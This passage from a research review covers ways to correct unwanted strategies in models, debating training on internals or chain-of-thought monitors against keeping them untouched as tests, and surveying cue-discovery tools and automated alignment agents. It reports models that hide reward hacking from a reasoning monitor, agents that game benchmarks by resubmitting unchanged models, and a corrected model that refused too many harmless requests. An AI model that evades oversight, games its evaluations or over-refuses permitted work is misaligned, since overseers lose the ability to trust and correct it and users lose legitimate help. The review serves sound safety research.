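If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone tracking only the hacking-related terms would have seen a large improvement while the problem got worse.

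Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. The frequency of hacking-related terms stayed about the same throughout that run, so the penalty probably caused the drop. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* warns more generally that a model trained against a monitor can learn to evade it.

### The case for an untouched test

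Some researchers and commentators conclude that developers should never train on internals. In 2025, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the most forbidden technique" (quoted in Byrnes, 2026, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*). He argued that developers should train only on a model's final output and reserve every technique for analysing how the model reached that output for finding misbehaviour.

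The argument is similar to the one for keeping a test set in machine learning. A score on held-out data is informative because nobody has optimised the model for it. An example shows what developers could lose. Suppose they train 100 models, of which 70 are safe, 27 have a fault that a probe detects, and 3 have a fault that it misses. If they use the probe only as a test and discard the models it flags, 70 of the remaining 73 (96%) are safe.

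If developers instead train against the probe until it flags none of the 100 models, the training must repair at least 26 of the 27 detectable faults to make 96% of the models safe. If it repairs 20 and only stops the probe from flagging the other seven, 90% of the models are safe, and the probe no longer helps to find the rest. Testing also has a drawback, because it repairs nothing. Developers lose 27 models and still have to find the cause of the fault.

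The alignment researcher John Wentworth applies the same reasoning to outputs. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026; CoT stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning), he objects even to training with human feedback on a model's answers, because it also rewards bad behaviour that looks good. His position is consistent, but it would rule out most of the methods developers now use to make models helpful and harmless.

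### Nanda's reply

Nanda draws the opposite conclusion from the same observation. All training optimises some stand-in for the behaviour developers want, and experiments are needed to show whether a probe score is a worse stand-in than a grade for the answer. Training on internals might even make some goals easier to specify, such as acting for the right reasons or behaving well for reasons other than being watched.

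He also doubts that the untouched test is very useful yet. In February 2026 he wrote that he knew of no lie detector he trusted, and that he considered Anthropic's use of interpretability in its safety reports experimental. If developers can't yet identify a dangerous model by examining its internals, they lose less by training on them. But this argument weakens as the tools improve, and damage to a future tool could be hard to notice in advance.

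According to Nanda, developers who train against a fixed probe can probably fit a new one to the finished model. If they instead refit the probe every 100 steps and keep training against it, each new probe becomes another target, and training tends to make the model harder to read in general. He expects repeated refitting to make the correction more effective but also more damaging to later tests.

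Wehner and Fritz's results offer some support for the claim about fixed probes. New probes still detected toxicity with an AUC of 0.957 to 0.973 after training with the penalty in the loss. They didn't test the more dangerous case, in which probes are refit during training. Their comparison run also raises a problem for Mowshowitz's rule. Training on the text classifier's preferences used only outputs, yet new probes did worse afterward (AUC 0.770) than after any training that involved a probe. If that result holds up, keeping internals out of training doesn't guarantee that they stay readable.

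One objection from readers of Nanda's essay is that developers who train on answers can still examine the written reasoning, and after that the activations, but if they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they have nothing further back to check. Nanda answers that "internals" covers many tools, and that others might still work after a method defeats linear probes. This is possible, but somebody would have to show it for each tool before relying on it.

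Nanda considers a probe in the reward less worrying than one in the loss because the optimizer gets no gradient through it. Another reader expects a probe in the reward to be more worrying, with effects that spread to more probes. According to the same discussion, an ordinary reward model is much like a probe on the last layer, and developers have used such models without obvious harm to interpretability. The comparison is imperfect because a reward model usually reads its own activations, not those of the model in training.

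The critic also objects that AI companies will adopt any useful method unless somebody has already shown that it hides misbehaviour. Nanda thinks outside researchers could easily test for this. He also expects companies to be slow to use internals in training their largest models, because it would complicate a delicate process. Others in the discussion disagree, and one estimates that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days.

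*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* takes a position between the two camps. It tentatively favours training on more proxies for good behaviour while reserving others for evaluation, rather than excluding a whole class of signals from training. This works only if the reserved detectors can still find faults after training on the rest, which the toxicity experiment checked for one trait in one small model.

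### Separating the reader from the learner

Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about language models, unless interpretability becomes good enough to detect every problematic thought. But he defends research on a different design, inspired by the human brain. People feel bad when they believe a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must turn a belief into a reward.

In his account, this works because the brain stores and updates beliefs and desires separately. Beliefs change when predictions fail, and desires change in response to rewards. An interpretability tool reads the beliefs and influences the reward, but the reward trains only the desires, so this training produces no gradient that directly changes the beliefs.

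In a later correction, Byrnes wrote that the separation removes the most direct pressure on the tool, but that rewards can still reinforce an undesirable plan that already exists and happens to score well. He presents the design as worth studying but does not promise that it would work.

Today's language models have no such division, since the same weights carry both kinds of information. The nearest equivalent might be to freeze every layer up to the probe and train only the later ones. The probe's readings could then change only through the text the model writes and reads back. A commenter suggests using gradient routing so that rewards based on internals update only the weights responsible for desires. Nobody knows whether such weights exist in current models, or whether developers could create them without making the model worse.

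Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, proposes controlling what a model learns from each training example. Its approach, called intentional design, would split the model into parts with understandable meanings, predict how an example would change each part, and alter the update before applying it. Goodfire describes this as a long-term aim and is not committed to any single technique. GRASP is a simple related method that removes one component from every update.

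Goodfire has also put probe scores in the reward. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), the aim is to reduce hallucinations, which are hard to grade automatically. As Goodfire explains, the process has four steps:

1. A probe finds the specific claims in a response that might be false.
2. Another probe judges whether each one is a hallucination.
3. If so, the model writes several possible corrections or retractions.
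4. Two more probes grade these, and the grades become the reward.

Critics reply that choosing among parts of an update makes a difference only if developers can interpret all the parts correctly, because the training pressure otherwise moves to the parts they don't understand. The worked example suggests that this objection is strongest when the data reward the unwanted strategy and offer no equally good alternative. Removing one understood component then leaves the full gain of 0.34 available through any other component that carries the same information. If a wanted solution scores equally well, using the cue through the remaining components doesn't improve the score, and an incomplete understanding may be enough.

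## What does each method need from the people overseeing it?

People have to notice an unwanted strategy, describe it in a form the method can use, supply the correction and check the result. In most experiments so far, the researchers already knew about the strategy because they had planted the cue themselves or chosen data with a known fault. Developers of a real model usually lack that knowledge.

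### Finding a cue that nobody planted

One approach is to have a language model guess which cues a dataset might contain, and then test every guess. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate this for text classifiers:

1. **Propose patterns.** GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches, without their labels, and suggests surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of Python that is true or false for any example, such as whether the hypothesis contains "never", "no" or "not". A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description.
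2. **Test the data.** The program runs every pattern on the examples and keeps those that accompany one label unusually often. The link has to appear in 70% of the examples and again in the remaining 30%.
3. **Test the classifier.** GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the right label. The Python code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen checks the label. The classifier counts as relying on the pattern if its probability for the associated label drops by more than three percentage points on average and chance is an unlikely explanation.
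4. **Correct the classifier.** The same code sorts the training data into groups with and without the pattern, which developers can balance or reweight for retraining.

On MNLI's sentence pairs, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, which the filters reduced to ten. The edits confirmed nine of the ten for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Researchers had already found several of these cues by hand. For example, BERT tended to answer that the hypothesis follows when the two sentences shared more than two words, and removing the overlap lowered the probability of that answer by 15 points.

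The pattern most strongly linked to a label in the data failed the test on both models. It pairs a word such as "always" in the premise with one such as "never" in the hypothesis. Removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, close to the 7.9 points for removing negation words. But the test had only 27 edited examples, which may have been too few to confirm a real effect.

Retraining with the discovered groups raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on shared words, from 52.4% to 65.0%. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that earlier work reached with hand-labelled groups. One run on the sentence pairs cost about $9.54 in model fees, and a human reviewer found that 94 of 100 edits kept the right label.

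Film reviews served as a control, because words such as "awful" are the reason for the negative labels they accompany. Testing 13 patterns of this kind with edits confirmed none of them. On CivilComments, however, the pattern with the largest effect was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". An insult is often a good reason to call a comment toxic, so a person still has to decide which of the confirmed patterns are illegitimate.

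*UNMASK* can't find a cue that can't be expressed in a line of code, such as a topic or a writing style. It can also miss simple cues. CivilComments labels mentions of eight identity groups, and the discovered patterns covered all of them except "male" and "female". Rare cues can be missed too, because the program discards patterns that match fewer than five examples. If a cue occurs in 250 of a million training examples, a random sample of 5,000 contains it only once or twice.

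*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) searches for cues in larger language models, described in ordinary language instead of code. A language model reads 30 inputs from a task and proposes factors that might affect the decision of the model being tested. It then writes pairs of inputs that differ in one factor, and the program counts how often the decision changes in each direction. This requires only the ability to query the model being tested.

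The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from a minority religion, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. The search also found factors that earlier manual studies didn't cover, such as how formally an applicant writes. When they secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour particular factors, the search detected 34 of the 40 planted biases.

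The search is designed to find hidden factors, so it drops any factor that the model states as a reason. Developers looking for unwanted strategies would want to keep those factors. The search also tests only factors that the proposing model generates, and the user has to decide whether each one is legitimate. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' GRASP needs no such proposals, but somebody still has to judge whether the direction it blocks is unwanted.

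### Describing the strategy and supplying the correction

The methods need different kinds of description. "Agrees with the user" is enough to write an inoculation prompt, but not enough to work out which words to mark for an attribution penalty. In the table, "no" under access means that developers can use the method through a company's fine-tuning service, or through ordinary queries where noted.

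| Method | What people must know beforehand | What people must write or label | Access to weights or activations? | How an overseer's error shows itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cue edits | the cue | edited examples with the same labels | no | an unedited copy of the cue keeps working, unnoticed until that copy changes |
| label-flipping edits | the task, but not the cue | edited examples with new labels | no | good features that editors left alone lose influence, and scores fall on other datasets |
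| averaging over edits | the cue and all its values | a rule or prompt for editing | no, only queries | answers still vary with the cue, or edits change the content |
| inoculation prompting | the undesired trait | a request for the trait | no | the trait remains, or returns under prompts that ordinary tests omit |
| stratified inoculation | the undesired trait | the request and a small clean set | no | a bad example in the clean set brings the trait back under ordinary prompts |
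| added harmless data | roughly what harm to expect | harmless examples | no | the trait returns on prompts that resemble the harmful data |
| answer matching | the cue | pairs of prompts, and a check of the clean answers | no | faults in the clean answers spread |
| activation matching | the cue | pairs of prompts | yes | faults on clean prompts spread |
| attribution penalty | where the cue is in each input | marks on examples | yes | attributions look right while an unmarked cue takes over |
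| ablation during fine-tuning | the undesired trait | contrasting texts, or ratings of directions | yes | the trait remains, or the model fails to learn the task |
| GRASP | nothing, if the unwanted part dominates the update | nothing, apart from inspecting the direction | yes | the model learns less of what it should |
| steering in use | the undesired trait | instructions for and against the trait | yes | refusals weaken, sometimes only under jailbreaks |
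| preventative steering | the undesired trait | instructions for and against the trait | yes | refusals or wanted traits change while exam scores stay the same |
| inoculation adapter | the undesired trait | examples of that trait alone | yes | the desired trait weakens |
| probe penalty | the undesired trait | labelled examples for the probe | yes | the probe's score improves but the behaviour doesn't |

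The methods also require different amounts of human work. A few dozen marked images were enough for one attribution penalty on digits, whereas label-flipping edits required hundreds of workers.

Overseers can easily catch some errors before training by counting the words that editors change most often. When Kaushik and colleagues did this, they found that workers making a negative review positive mostly removed words such as "bad", "worst" and "waste" and inserted words such as "great", "good" and "best". Such a count takes minutes and can show that editors are changing only a few kinds of feature. Other errors are harder to catch because the usual score stays the same or even improves.

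### How much of the work can AI take over?

AI can already do much of the work of designing a correction, provided that people have defined the failure and a way to measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this work to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to correct ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking, in models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes per attempt and shared their results.

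Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that achieves 50% on two benchmarks and nothing on a third gets an overall score of zero, so the agents could not succeed by fixing only the easiest benchmark.

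The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents never saw. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours on each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

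Chen and colleagues classified all 1,601 methods that the agents proposed. Ordinary fine-tuning was the main training method in 56% of them, and preference training in 28%. Activation steering supplemented the main method in 24%. Of all the methods, 55% used pairs of examples that differ in only one respect, much like counterfactual examples, and 74% used answers written by the model itself.

One proposed method against deception used pairs of prompts that were identical except for a planted statement, which was true in one and false in the other. The model had to affirm the true statement and correct the false one, so it could not succeed by ignoring every planted statement. Consistency training lacks this contrast, which may be why it also makes models ignore correct suggestions.

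In an experiment on sycophancy, restricting the agents to certain methods showed how much each ingredient contributed:

| What the agents could use | Best overall score |
|---|---|
| ordinary fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| the same, plus a term that keeps the model close to a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
| any method | 26.4% |

The winning method in the last row steered a copy of the model away from sycophancy by changing its activations, then trained the model to imitate that copy. Each row comes from a single search on one small model, so the result may not apply to other failures.

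A weaker model can also help correct a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% in an alignment audit. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

### Why the failure has to be measurable

The agents can only improve scores on benchmarks that people give them. Before the experiment, Chen and colleagues chose the failures, collected benchmarks and inspected about 25 examples and 25 responses from each benchmark. If nobody has noticed an unwanted strategy, there is no benchmark for it and the agents can't work on correcting it.

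A single benchmark is also a poor guide. When agents optimised only one test of prompt injection, their best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that test, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two other tests of the same failure. A monitor also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that missing benchmarks are only part of the difficulty. Some research tasks have clear criteria for success, such as making an experiment's code run, but others depend on judgments that people often get wrong, such as whether good test results mean that a model is safe. If developers train agents to produce research that reviewers approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those that reviewers miss.

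Agents that share the same weights and training data may make the same mistakes. Suppose two tests each miss a faulty model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 1% of the time, but if they always miss the same models, both miss it 10% of the time. A developer who wrongly assumes independence would underestimate the risk tenfold. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this can happen but don't measure how often. Their argument applies directly to a correction whose tests all come from the same AI system.

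### Checking the corrected model

A sound check covers new cues as well as the one that developers set out to correct. Matton and colleagues provide a measure of a cue's influence that needs no labels. They use it to decide how to average a model's answers, but it would also work as an audit:

Δ = average of [log-odds with cue value *s* − log-odds with cue value *s*′]

In the worked example, changing the cue from −1 to +1 raises the log-odds of a positive answer by 5.89, twice the cue's weight of 2.94. After a successful correction, Δ should be close to zero. Testers can then repeat the measurement for other candidate cues. The second cue from the first section, with a weight of 2.20, would still give a Δ of 4.39, showing that it had replaced the first. Shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so testers should also look at individual inputs.

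The check also needs prompts that resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues' experiments suggest using prompts that copy the data's format, mention its subject, repeat the purpose that users gave, or reverse the meaning of the inoculation prompt. For comparison, testers should give the same prompts to the original model and to one trained on harmless data of the same kind.

An average over many questions can hide misalignment that remains on a few of them. After harmless training, 0.41% of GPT-4o's answers to code-like prompts were still misaligned, and most of those came from two of the eight questions. At that rate, a test with 100 answers would find no misaligned answers about two times in three. Testers would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

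Finally, the check needs a measure that was not used in training or in choosing the method. Ravuru and Srivastava kept their edited examples out of the retraining data so they could use them as a test. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they added a separate audit in which a language model invents new scenarios and grades the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. Above the middle of the ranking, higher benchmark scores did not come with visibly better audit results.

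This measure should include behaviour that the correction is not meant to change. In a week-long search on a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest safety score was 48, while the best submission that passed every check scored 22. The higher-scoring model failed because it refused too many harmless requests, which was also a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections in that search.
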